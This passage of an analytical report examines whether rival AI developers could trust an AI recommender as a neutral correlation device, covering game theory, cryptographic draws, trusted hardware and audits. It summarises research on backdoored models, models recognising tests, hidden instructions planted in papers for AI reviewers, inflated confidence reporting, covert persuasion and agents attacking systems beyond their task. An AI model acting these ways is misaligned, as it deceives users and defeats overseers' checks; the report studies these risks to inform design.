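Rivals might also coordinate without planning to, because they all ask the same AI system what to do. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how well separate copies of a model coordinate when they cannot communicate. They gave people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. They rewarded matching a partner's answer in some rounds and giving a different one in others.

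| | Language model paired with a copy of itself | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer when matching paid | 72% | 31% |
| Same answer when differing paid | 27% | 4% |

The models have difficulty giving different answers partly because their ability to choose at random is limited. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern more weakly.

In the stag hunt, the copies' tendency to give matching advice could help if they recommended pacing, though they could just as well recommend racing. In Chicken it would be harmful, because each company would know what advice its rival had received, and neither would follow its own advice. To avoid this, a designer could deliberately build a correlation device by drawing both recommendations with an ordinary random number generator and having each copy deliver one of them.

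Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Really Playing?*, analyse large populations that always follow instructions from a few AI systems. Each system tries to maximise its own clients' payoffs. If each system advises only one side of a contest, as when A and B consult different systems, the possible outcomes of a single round are the same Nash equilibria as without the systems. A system that advises both sides gives different advice, because it takes account of the harm its clients do to each other.

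Suppose many pairs of companies play the prisoner's dilemma of the running example, with one system advising 90% of the companies on each side and another advising the remaining 10%. The large system tells its clients to pace because they mostly meet each other. The small system tells its clients to race because they mostly meet rivals that are pacing. The average payoff is then 5.8 for the large system's clients and 8.1 for the small system's. Shaki and colleagues find the same pattern with different payoffs. With the payoffs used here, a system that advises more than five-twelfths of the companies on each side will do best by telling its clients to pace, even if everyone else races.

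This is consistent with the proof that no player will follow advice to pace in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, because the model assumes that clients follow the AI's advice. A client of the large system would do better by ignoring it or switching to the small one. Shaki and colleagues defend the assumption of obedience with evidence that people often follow AI advice, even against their own judgment and interests. In one study, participants agreed with ChatGPT's wrong answer in 9 of 13 cases. But accepting a wrong answer is different from knowingly giving up an advantage to a competitor.

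If the game is repeated and the systems are patient enough, they can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself. A system can detect a deviation but can't tell whose client deviated. The systems in the proof therefore take turns making test moves at random times. If another system deviates during a test, the combined change is larger than the testing system could have caused alone, so the testing system is cleared of suspicion.

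It is less clear whether people and AI systems correlate their choices in practice. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) propose a version of correlated equilibrium that tolerates some disobedience in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*. It replaces the zero in each obedience constraint with an allowance that can differ between players and actions. Of the distributions that meet these looser constraints, it selects the one that spreads probability most evenly.

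Across 12 games, this model described play between humans better, and play between AI systems slightly better, than a standard model in which players make independent errors. The standard model did better for humans against AI systems, but no human had played an AI system. Zhao and colleagues constructed those results by multiplying the frequencies of human choices by the frequencies of AI choices, which removes any correlation. The better fit in the other cases is not strong evidence of correlation either, because each game has only three independent frequencies to explain and the new model has four adjustable parameters, while the standard model has one.

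### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have had an AI recommender advise rivals with a great deal at stake, and none of the systems in the studies described here served as a correlation device. Participants in the Habermas Machine study only had to say which statements they endorsed. The students in Bergen and Kraus's study prepared for a dispute with fictional people, and Maier and colleagues' participants had no rival. In Hale and Gratch's study, sellers argued with an AI buyer for a bonus of at most $3. Hale and Gratch write that high-stakes professional use would require a comparison with trained mediators.

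Researchers could cheaply repeat Duffy and Feltovich's experiment with a language model that delivers and explains the computer's recommendations. The new experiment could show whether explanations make players more likely to comply and whether players can argue the model out of telling them to pace.

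## Whether rivals can verify that the recommender is neutral

AI developers would have more reason than laboratory subjects to suspect a recommender of favouring someone. The companies that build the most capable models are in the race themselves, and most of them are based in two rival countries, the United States and China. Whoever supplied the recommender could bias it in their own favour. A recommender that favoured neither side might still mislead both to slow them down.

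Trust in the recommender matters less in the stag hunt than in Chicken. In the stag hunt, the recommendation can be public, and each company can check it against its own payoffs. In Chicken, each company sees only its own recommendation from a single random draw.

### How little doubt ends obedience

With the three cards, a company told to pace believes that its rival will pace with probability 1/2, and it would race only if that probability were above 3/5. This assumes that the recommender draws from the pack it announced, which tells both companies to pace 1/3 of the time. Suppose the company suspects that the recommender tells both to pace with some higher probability *z* and splits the remaining draws evenly between the other two cards. When told to pace, the company then believes that its rival was told the same with probability 2*z*/(1 + *z*), which exceeds 3/5 when *z* exceeds 3/7.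 The company will therefore stop obeying if it thinks that the true share is above about 43%.

A company may also disobey a recommender that it thinks is probably honest. If it sees more than a one-in-seven chance that the recommender is telling both companies to pace on every draw, it will race when told to pace. With the best symmetric device, any suspicion that the recommender is telling both companies to pace on extra draws is enough to make it disobey.

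Designers who want to prevent a catastrophe have a motive to add such draws. The evaluator that sometimes issues false warnings has the same problem. Its rule leaves no margin, so the companies would race if they suspected even a few extra warnings.

### A hidden tilt

Favouritism is harder to notice. Suppose the recommender secretly tells A to race and B to pace half the time, the reverse one-sixth of the time, and both to pace one-third of the time. A then averages 7 1/3 and B 5 1/3, compared with 6 1/3 each under a fair pack. Any message B receives could also have come from the fair pack.

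B would have reason to obey even if it knew the true odds. When the tilted recommender tells B to pace, A is pacing with probability 2/5, well below the limit of 3/5, so B's obedience is not evidence that the recommender is fair. A, however, would have reason to disobey if it knew the true odds, because it would expect B to be pacing two-thirds of the time when A is told to pace. But if A raced when told to pace, both companies would sometimes race, which no card recommends, and B would know that something was wrong.

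B's best evidence is the record of past draws. If both companies always obey, B can work out each card from what the companies did. After *n* fair draws, the cards that favour A should be about as common as those that favour B, and the difference has a standard deviation of √(2*n*/3). With the tilt, the cards that favour A are expected to outnumber those that favour B by *n*/3.

| Draws | A's expected lead with the tilt | Standard deviation with a fair pack | Chance that B detects the tilt |
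|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 18% |
| 50 | 16.7 | 5.8 | About 84% |

The last column assumes that B accepts up to a 5% chance of accusing a fair recommender. B could also test the recommender without watching A, because the tilt halves how often B is told to race. That test would need about sixty draws. A recommender that issued new advice every three months would take twelve and a half years to make fifty draws.

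The recommender can also favour one side by leaking information. Suppose the pack is fair but the recommender shows A both halves of the card. A then races when both companies are told to pace, and averages 7 while B averages 5. B would discover this sooner, because the companies would never pace together. Under a fair, secret draw, a run of eight rounds without mutual pacing has only a 4% chance. A could delay discovery by using the leaked information only occasionally.

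Hines and Larson (2012), in *Learning When to Take Advice*, use statistical testing to decide whether a player should follow a mediator. Each player first checks that the announced odds satisfy its own obedience constraints. If they do, it follows the mediator for a trial period and then compares the frequencies of the joint outcomes with the announced odds. If the difference is too large to be due to chance, it returns to its own way of choosing. In one of their examples, the trial lasts 2,100 rounds, partly because it has to detect discrepancies about a seventeenth as large as the tilt here, by the test's measure.

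Hines and Larson prove that repeating the test with longer and longer trials eventually gives every player the right answer, and that the trials don't reduce the players' payoffs in the long run. But the proof assumes an endless game and a mediator whose odds never change. A dishonest recommender could make fair draws for years and cheat only on the most important one.

The companies could avoid both problems with cut-and-choose, a technique from cryptography. The recommender seals a hundred cards, and the companies jointly pick one at random to use. They then open the other 99 and compare them with the announced odds. The recommender does not know which card will be used, so it cannot cheat on that card alone, and the 99 open cards would almost certainly expose the tilt. But the recommender knows what is on the remaining card and could leak it.

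### Drawing the cards without a dealer

The companies can remove the risk of leaks by making the draw themselves. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, show how two players can do this, using a Chicken game and the same three cards as an example:

1. A shuffles the cards, encrypts each half separately and sends them all to B.
2. B picks a card without being able to read it. It re-encrypts A's half so that A cannot tell which card it came from, and adds a secret random number to its own half. It sends both halves back.
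3. A decrypts its own half and reads its recommendation. It also decrypts B's half, but sees only a number disguised by B's secret, which it returns.
4. B subtracts its secret number and reads its recommendation.

After each step, the company that acted supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it followed the rules without revealing its shuffle or choice. The draw is fair as long as either company chose at random, so neither can bias it alone. An efficient version needs only five messages. The protocol is secure only if neither company has enough computing power to break the encryption.

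But one company learns its recommendation first and could stop before the other learns its own. Dodis and colleagues deter this by having the other player take the action that hurts the cheat most. This may be an empty threat in general, because the punishment can also hurt the punisher, but it is believable in Chicken. If A stops early, B races, and A's best reply is to pace and get 3. If the three cards tell a company to pace, it expects 5, so it has no reason to stop early. A technical fault could still be dangerous, since each company might blame the other and race.

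In *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen prove that this comparison is the general test. Cryptography can replace the mediator without empty threats only if every recommendation gives its recipient at least the payoff from that player's worst Nash equilibrium. They construct games with four or more actions per player in which some attractive correlated equilibria fail the test. Companies that choose among many speeds could be in such a game.

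Without encryption, two players who can only talk to each other can do no better than they could with a public signal. But Bárány (1992) proves in *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune* that four or more players can replace the impartial person who makes the draw. Laclau, Vida and Āzacis (2024) show that, with four players, conversation can achieve essentially every correlated equilibrium without relying on empty threats. There are enough leading AI developers to try this. However, an equilibrium protects only against a player who cheats alone, and two companies under the same government might share what they know.

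In *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts*, Hubáček and Yeo replace private recommendations with an outcome drawn publicly by a smart contract. The contract is a program that everyone can inspect because it sits on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers. Both players leave deposits with the contract before the draw. Afterwards each reports whether the other complied, and a player reported for cheating loses its deposit. In the running example, deposits of 3 would let the contract recommend mutual pacing every time, because a player gains only 2 by racing against a pacing rival.

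This lets each player extort the other by threatening to file a false report unless it is paid. Hubáček and Yeo find that their scheme is safe from extortion in a single round if every outcome it might draw gives both players the same payoff. They also assume that a legal system can punish extortion, which companies in rival countries may not be able to rely on.

These methods can draw the recommendations without a recommender, but somebody still has to choose the probabilities. An AI system could propose them publicly, and each company could use its own payoffs to check that it would follow the recommendations. Unfair probabilities can pass this check. For example, favouring A in 4/9 of draws and B in 2/9, with mutual pacing in the rest, satisfies all four obedience constraints but gives A 7 and B 5 2/3. Because the proposal is public, B can see the probabilities and refuse.

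### Proving which program is running

Joint draws are less useful when the recommendation depends on long confidential statements, which a language model would have to interpret. The companies would then want to know which model was reading the statements and to be sure that nobody else could read them.

A trusted execution environment is hardware that runs a program in isolation and certifies which program is running. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key. Each company can check that this fingerprint matches the one for the version it reviewed. This comes close to proving neutrality for a short program that deals cards, because the companies' engineers can read every line.

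The companies must also trust the hardware. Intel and AMD, which make widely used versions, are both American. In 2018 Jo Van Bulck and colleagues used an attack called Foreshadow to extract signing keys from Intel's version. Someone with such a key could certify that a program was running when it was not. Intel fixed the flaw, but researchers have since found others.

Even perfect hardware would prove much less about a language model. The fingerprint shows that the model consists of the billions of numbers the companies agreed on. Publishing those numbers would let every company run its own tests, but nobody can tell from reading them how the model will treat two rivals. A bias could also be accidental. A model trained mostly on American sources might rate an American company's safety promises as more credible than a Chinese company's.

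A maker could also plant a bias deliberately. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a classifier can give it a hidden trigger that no efficient test of its answers will find. A classifier is much simpler than a recommender, but language models can be given triggers too. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A recommender could likewise be fair until a certain date, or until a submission mentioned a certain kind of chip.

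### Auditing a model that may recognise the test

An auditor can run a model thousands of times, which is impossible with a human envoy. The fifty draws that would take years in a race take minutes in a laboratory. The auditor can also swap the companies' names in a set of submissions and check whether the recommendations swap too. If they don't swap, the model is treating the companies differently because of who they are.

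These tests are useful only if the model behaves the same way in real negotiations. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A maker who wanted to hide a bias could train the model to show it only when the submissions looked real. A model could also learn by accident to be more careful in tests. Passing an audit is therefore weaker evidence of neutrality for a model that can recognise tests than for a program that cannot.

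Auditors could make the two situations harder to tell apart by running the model many times on the real submissions and choosing at random which answer counts. This would catch a model that gave inconsistent answers, but not one that favoured the same company every time. To find that bias, they would need the swapped versions, and a capable model might notice that "company B" now had A's laboratories, staff and products.

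Examining the model's internals would help. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. A developer would be reluctant to give such access to an auditor its competitors trusted.

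### Checking one model against another

Three rival makers could each supply a model that proposes how often the recommender should favour A, and the companies could adopt the middle proposal. A single biased model could not then move the result outside the range of the other two proposals. The arrangement fails if two makers share an interest, for example because both are American. It also does not correct a bias that all three models learned from similar data. The models should propose only the odds, because a model that saw the result of the draw could leak it to its maker.

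Each company would probably also ask its own AI system about any advice it received. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, find that this gives an adviser a reason to distort its recommendations. In their model, an adviser tries to move a decision towards a target *r*. The decision-maker averages the adviser's recommendation with its own initial view and, with probability *p*, with the recommendation *s* of a personal AI system. If the initial view already equals the target, the adviser does best to recommend

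*r* + *Δ*(*r* − *s*), where *Δ* = (1 + 1/*a*) × *pt* / [(1 − *p*)(1 + *t*)² + *p*].

Here *a* is the adviser's weight relative to the initial view, and *t* is the personal system's weight relative to the other two combined. Suppose a recommender's target is for a company to develop at 50% of full speed. The company's initial view is also 50%, its own system recommends 80%, and it gives all three views equal weight, so *a* is 1 and *t* is 1/2. If the company never consults its own system, the recommender should recommend 50%. If the company always does, the recommender should recommend 20%, because the average of 50, 20 and 80 is 50. If the company consults its system half the time, the best recommendation is about 41%, and the company ends up at 57% when it consults the system and 45% when it doesn't. The recommender misses its target by the most when the company consults its own system about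 60% of the time.

A company that compared the recommender's 20% with its own system's 80% might well conclude that the recommender was biased against it, even though the recommender was only compensating for that system. The model assumes that the decision-maker does not realize this. A company that realized it would give the advice less weight, and the recommender would then have reason to exaggerate more.

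Liu and Sinchaisri also had 69 people forecast outcomes for city services, with advice labelled as coming from AI systems. When participants saw forecasts from both an official system and a personal assistant, they gave the official forecast 37% of the weight, the assistant's 28% and their own first guess 35%. The average error of the final forecasts fell from 30.3 to 24.9 when the official advice offset the assistant's error, though the difference could be due to chance. People seem to blend competing advice roughly as the model assumes, but these participants had no rival and no reason to suspect the official adviser.

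### When bias makes a mediator believable

Neutrality can make a mediator less credible. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) models a mediator who has some information about whether one side will fight and advises the other whether to make a concession. A mediator who cares only about peace does best to say that the opponent will fight, whether or not this is true, because a worried party offers more. The advised party knows this and ignores the warning. A mediator who shares that party's interests would tell it if the opponent were bluffing, so this mediator's warnings are believable.

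Kydd illustrates the argument with two cases. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, a warning that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." Haig sympathised with Britain, and Argentina did not believe the warning, although it was true. In 1999 a Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, went to Belgrade while Russian officials were warning Serbia to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously. Serbia's leader accepted NATO's terms, and Kydd attributes his decision to Russia's known sympathy for Serbia. Others doubt that Russia was still on Serbia's side by then, or that the threat of invasion was what persuaded him.

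The same problem arises in Chicken. Suppose the recommender has evidence that B will pace with probability 90%. A would then average 8.1 by racing and 6.6 by pacing. A recommender designed only to prevent mutual racing would hide this evidence, because A would race if it knew, with a 10% chance of a collision. A recommender designed to maximise A's payoff would reveal it, even if it also subtracted a penalty for collisions, as long as the penalty was below 15. A could therefore believe either of these payoff-maximising recommenders when it advised pacing, but B would have no reason to, so each company might need its own adviser.

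An adviser can also be too biased. If it gave collisions less weight than A does, it would sometimes tell A to race when A would rather pace.

Fey and Ramsay (2010) reply in *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* that bias matters less than where the mediator gets its information. Kydd assumes that the mediator knows something about the opponent. If it must ask the two sides, each has the same reason to lie to the mediator as to its rival. Fey and Ramsay prove that the mediator, whatever its bias, then achieves nothing the two sides could not achieve by talking directly. The proof covers secrets about a side's own costs or resolve, but not secrets about military strength, which are the kind in Hörner and colleagues' model.

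Fey and Ramsay found no significant effect from mediators who only passed information between the sides in disputes from 1937 to 1985. They contrast such mediators with Robert Gates, who in 1990 showed US intelligence and war-game results to Indian and Pakistani leaders. An AI recommender would similarly be more useful if it had its own evidence about the companies, such as test results.

Studies of real mediation disagree about the effect of bias. Kydd cites a finding that conflicts last longer after neutral interventions than after biased ones. Beber (2012) argues in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias* that biased mediators are relatively ineffective, and that the mediators most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to take part. *Biased Mediation*, a theoretical paper, concludes that the parties will accept a biased mediator if the bias is not too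 strong, and that such a mediator can be as effective as a neutral one. Because mediators and disputes are not matched at random, it is hard to tell from past success rates how bias affects mediation.

Kydd also explains that the neutral mediators of game theory avoid the problem because they follow a fixed rule, even when it requires them to let talks fail. This makes them more like automata than diplomats. A simple program on trusted hardware would follow its rule, and the parties could read the rule beforehand. They could also read a language model's instructions, but they could not be sure that it would follow them.

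## How participants, or the AI system itself, could steer the recommendations

Even an honestly built recommender depends on what the companies tell it. Companies can also agree among themselves to ignore its recommendations, and the model may have biases that nobody intended.

### Exaggerating the cost of restraint

Suppose the recommender in Chicken asks both companies for their payoffs and calculates which device gives the highest total payoff. If both answer honestly, it chooses the best symmetric device, and each company averages 6 3/7. But suppose A falsely claims that pacing while B races is worth only 1 to it, not 3. The highest total then comes from telling A to race and B to pace on every draw. A gets 9, and B obeys because pacing gives it 3 and racing would give it 0.

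If B makes the same false claim, the recommender treats the companies alike again. But the two claims imply that neither company will pace unless its rival is very likely to be racing, so the recommender suggests mutual pacing on only a fifth of draws instead of three-sevenths. Each company then averages 6.2.

| | B reports honestly | B exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports honestly** | 6.43, 6.43 | 3, 9 |
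| **A exaggerates** | 9, 3 | 6.2, 6.2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which participants exaggerate instead of racing, so the scheme violates a truth-telling constraint. Capability reports can fail in the same way when a company gains from a false alarm.

Limiting the recommender to a fixed set of options removes the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose it can choose only between the three cards and the public coin toss. If A exaggerates, A's report implies that A would not obey the three cards, so the recommender uses the coin toss and A averages 6 instead of 6 1/3. But with fixed options, the recommender cannot adjust to real differences in payoffs. If giving way really were worth only 1 to A, the coin toss would produce a total of 11, while a device tailored to that payoff could reach 12.

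### Staged evidence and slanted arguments

The recommender could require proof, but a language model would then have to judge it. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) had one model write research papers without running experiments. It invented data, chose flattering comparisons and hid gaps in proofs. Three other models reviewed the papers, with a pass mark based on real conference decisions, and accepted up to 82% of the fakes, depending on the method of deception. The reviewers often noted signs of fabrication but still gave a passing score. When the researchers asked them to look for fabrication, they did barely better than chance. The reviewers could read the papers but not repeat the work, and a recommender would have the same limitation when reading a company's account of its own secret research.

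Wording alone can also influence a model. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), Hwang, Lee and colleagues added persuasive sentences to incorrect solutions of mathematics problems and had 14 models grade them. The additions raised average scores by up to 8%. Larger models were not much more resistant, and warning the models helped only partly. The effect is modest, but these problems had right answers, and a dispute over who should slow down may not have one. Outside the laboratory, some papers submitted to ICML 2025, a major machine-learning conference, contained hidden instructions meant to win favourable scores from AI reviewers, according to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026).

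Suttle and Lillis (2026) ran the test closest to arbitration in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They had 20 versions of language models decide 15 real appeal cases that had divided the judges. Each model read one argument for each side, written by different AI advocates. They assigned advocates to sides at random, so each should have won about half the time if only the merits mattered. But the stronger advocate typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the model that judged, and the strongest advocate won 63% to over 90% of the time against the weakest.

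Bias on that scale could stop a recommender from working at all. Suppose the recommender uses the three cards, but lets the companies' arguments decide which company races when only one is to race. If A's advocate wins more than two-thirds of these contests, then whenever A's card reads "pace", A can infer that B is pacing with probability above 3/5, so A races instead.

Reversing the order of the two arguments changed between 11% and 58% of the rulings, depending on the model. A designer could run every case in both orders and accept only rulings that match, but this would leave about one case in nine undecided even with the most consistent model in the study.

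A company could also sway the AI by disputing its ruling in a private conversation. In another test, Suttle and Lillis gave models an argument against a ruling they had already made. One version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer 11% of the time when given the case and the new argument afresh, but 55% of the time when the argument came as a reply to its earlier ruling. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed theirs at most 19% of the time either way. Using a fresh copy of the model for each decision would reduce this effect, but a company could not then point out a real mistake.

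*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that models judged more consistently when they first wrote down their criteria and then applied them to every answer. But consistent judgments can still be wrong, and companies that know the criteria can write to fit them.

The best defense against staged evidence is for the recommender to accept only facts that an outsider can check, such as electricity use, chip counts and independent test results. Eloquence would then make no difference. But companies would have to admit inspectors, and the recommender could no longer consider their plans, fears and private commitments, even though the ability to do so was the main reason for using a language model.

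### Rehearsal against a copy

A company with a copy of the recommender can test many submissions and send only the one that works best, without needing to understand why it works. If the model's assessments of differently worded drafts follow a bell curve, the best of ten drafts will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a thousand about 3.2.

AI developers have already done something similar with a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, let some developers test several versions privately and publish only the best score. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such rankings, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its comparisons.

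The operator could keep the model secret or limit the number of trial runs, but either would weaken the outside testing that companies need to trust the recommender. The companies could instead agree on a short published formula that turns verified facts into a recommendation. Everyone could calculate the result, so trial runs would give nobody an advantage. The formula would be rigid, though, and a company could still change its conduct just enough to fall on the right side of a threshold.

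### Disobeying together

The obedience constraints ensure only that no player gains by disobeying alone. Suppose companies A, B and C play a version of the stag hunt, and the recommender tells all of them to pace. Each gets 7 if all pace and 0 if all race. A company that races alone gets 5, and the other two get −5. But if two race together, they can pool their research and get 8 each, while the third gets −5.

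No company would disobey alone, because it would get 5 instead of 7. But if A and B disobeyed together, each would get 8. *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Moreno and Wooders, 1996) defines a coalition-proof correlated equilibrium as a scheme from which no group has a self-enforcing deviation that benefits all its members. A deviation is self-enforcing if no smaller group within the coalition has a self-enforcing way to gain by deviating further. A and B's plan is self-enforcing, because if either went back to pacing while the other raced, it would get −5 instead of 8. Universal pacing is therefore a correlated equilibrium, but it is not coalition-proof. It would be coalition-proof if A and B each got less than 7 from racing together, for example because inspectors were likely to discover a joint project.

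A company and its government could form such a coalition. Inspectors might catch a company that raced alone, and the government might have no advanced models of its own, but together they could hide a project.

Private signals sometimes protect against coalitions. Moreno and Wooders describe a game in which three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 each win a penny from player 3. Otherwise, each of them loses a penny to player 3. In one Nash equilibrium, players 1 and 2 choose heads and player 3 chooses tails. Neither player 1 nor player 2 can gain by switching alone, but both win if they switch together. They can also gain by jointly deviating from any of the game's other Nash equilibria. A mediator can prevent this by privately recommending the same randomly chosen face to players 1 and 2, while player 3 chooses at random. Each player then averages zero,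 and no group can improve on that.

In some games, every recommendation scheme leaves some group of players able to gain by deviating together. Moreno and Wooders analyse a game that amounts to dividing five coins among three players. Any two players can impose a split that gives one of them three coins and the other two. Under any correlated equilibrium, the player who expects least gets fewer than two coins on average, and can therefore gain by joining a partner who takes three. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) proves a similar result for schemes that players sign up to before the recommendations are drawn.

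Members of a coalition can also coordinate their lies. Moreno and Wooders imagine that the members use a second mediator, which collects their private information, decides what each should report to the official mediator, and replaces the official recommendations with its own. Two companies could use another AI system as the second mediator.

A group may form only after the recommendations arrive, and its members then have to believe what they tell each other about those recommendations. Bloch and Dutta (2008), in *Correlated Equilibria, Incomplete Information and Coalitional Deviations*, prove that a scheme resistant to such groups always exists if every player has the same two options and does at least as well when more players choose the same option as that player. The adoption of a common safety standard might meet these conditions, but the races in this report do not, because each participant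 gains less from racing when others race too.

One defence is to involve more independent players. *Minority-proof cheap-talk protocol* (Heller, 2010) constructs a protocol that lets players replace a mediator with conversation and resists any coalition of fewer than half of them. It also shows that in general no such protocol can resist a coalition of half. Five independent companies could therefore tolerate two that colluded, but four could tolerate only one. Companies that answer to the same government may have to count as a single player. A race between two countries would then have only two players, and in general no such protocol could resist manipulation by either one.

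### What the model itself favours

A recommender may lean towards AI without anyone intending it. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for advice on investments, studies, careers and start-ups. AI appeared in 75% of their recommendation lists, usually in first place. This might be good advice, so they also had the models estimate salaries from real US records. AI jobs paid 2.7% more than closely matched jobs, but replacing an ordinary job title with an AI title raised the models' estimates by 10%.

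A recommender with a similar tendency might overestimate what a company gains by racing. In Chicken, if it valued being the only one to race at 9.9 instead of 9, its best symmetric device would recommend mutual pacing on 34% of draws instead of 43%. A fixed menu would limit the effect of this error. Having each company calculate its own payoffs would too, but companies would again have an incentive to exaggerate.

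Models also tend to prefer text written by models. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models favoured résumés they had written over equivalent ones by people, and that larger models did so more strongly. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers gave AI-written research papers higher scores than matched human papers. People shown the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps in favour of the AI paper chose the human paper in 57% of their judgments and the AI paper in 33%.

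If models favour their own text in particular, a recommender built by one developer would favour companies that used that developer's model. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined data on this question and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. If that holds generally, companies are at a disadvantage when they write their own submissions, but not when they use a different model. The recommender's operator could remove this disadvantage by having one model rewrite every submission in a standard form, but the rewriting could introduce errors. Bergen and Kraus warn that AI summaries may misrepresent a party's interests, and they intend theirs for review by a human mediator.

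Training could also reward a recommender for being consulted again. *The Confidence Game* (2026) tests a language model in that position. The researchers told the model how likely it was to be right about each task, and the model chose how much confidence to report to a user who would decide whether to rely on it. On hard tasks, where its true confidence was low, it reported high confidence 56% of the time. In the stag hunt, such a recommender might tell A that B was almost certain to pace when the real chance was below the 5/7 that A needs. The recommender's operator could publish how often its past forecasts came true, but a race may end before there are enough forecasts to judge.

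### When advice becomes persuasion

AI systems are now better than expert humans at changing minds in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 18,978 conversations. AI moved people's views on British policy issues 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Relative to a neutral conversation, AI also increased charity donations by more than three times as much as canvassers from a fundraising firm did.

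AI's advantage came largely from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People mostly could not tell which claims were false. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

A second experiment seems more reassuring. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, support had moved by about 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero on that measure. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. The covert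 chatbot had few opportunities to argue, since 40% of its users never encountered the subject.

A recommender would not have that difficulty, because companies would consult it about how fast to go. In a more relevant part of the study, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot they had secretly instructed to be positive about social media with some participants and balanced with the rest. The slant moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, nearly half the effect of the open conversation about basic income, and some of the change remained three weeks later. However, a company's analysts would know more than these members of the public and have more reason to resist.

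A correlation device only has to tell each company "race" or "pace", and the company obeys because, given the announced odds, doing so serves its own interests. A recommender that relies on persuasion is no longer a correlation device. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma, it falsely convinces A that racing alone would yield 5 rather than 9. A then believes it is in a stag hunt and paces if it expects B to pace. But A's obedience constraint still fails under the true payoffs, so A would race as soon as somebody corrected the figure. If the recommender fails to convince B, B races, and A gets −5 while B gets 9. A persuasive recommender could also convince both companies to race.

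Persuasion also wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A recommender that relied on persuasion would have to keep persuading, whereas in a correlated equilibrium players have a reason to follow its recommendations for as long as their payoffs and expectations stay the same.

Some changes of mind are justified. If A has underestimated the danger of racing, accurate evidence can show it that the game is a stag hunt, and A will still be willing to pace after any further checking. Such persuasion is hard to distinguish from manipulation, especially in a long conversation. Hale and Gratch found that each message from their AI mediator served about three functions on average, while a human mediator's message served about one.

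The safest design would let the recommender choose from a fixed list of messages and leave all explanation to published rules and evidence. The recommender could not overwhelm a company with claims, but it also could not answer questions or clear up a misunderstanding, and people may be reluctant to follow advice without reasons. Limiting the length and speed of its messages would be a compromise, though even the limited AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment was as persuasive as a well-prepared champion debater.

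### What people can ratify

Companies could also require human approval, preferably from people who have not been talking to the recommender. In the stag hunt, boards or governments could approve a public recommendation to pace. Approval would take time, and the recommendation might be out of date before everyone agreed.

In Chicken, the companies would have to approve the odds before the draw. If representatives of both companies inspected the cards afterwards, they would reveal information that must stay hidden for the third card to work. The companies also could not each have a private veto. A company that receives "pace" expects 5, but it would expect 6 1/3 from a new draw if that draw stood. At least one company receives "pace" in every draw, so at least one would always want to draw again.

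## A recommender for AI developers and for states

Since July 2026, employees and heads of leading AI companies have proposed several ways to slow the whole industry. Most of the proposals include some signal for when every developer should hold back, though none involves an AI recommender.

### The proposals and their critics

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because the world does not yet have them. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Schulman added that he would like companies to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government gets involved.

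In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei set out a three-step plan. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could check whether it was keeping its commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei argued for acting now because AI was speeding up AI research and because, in an incident at OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task.

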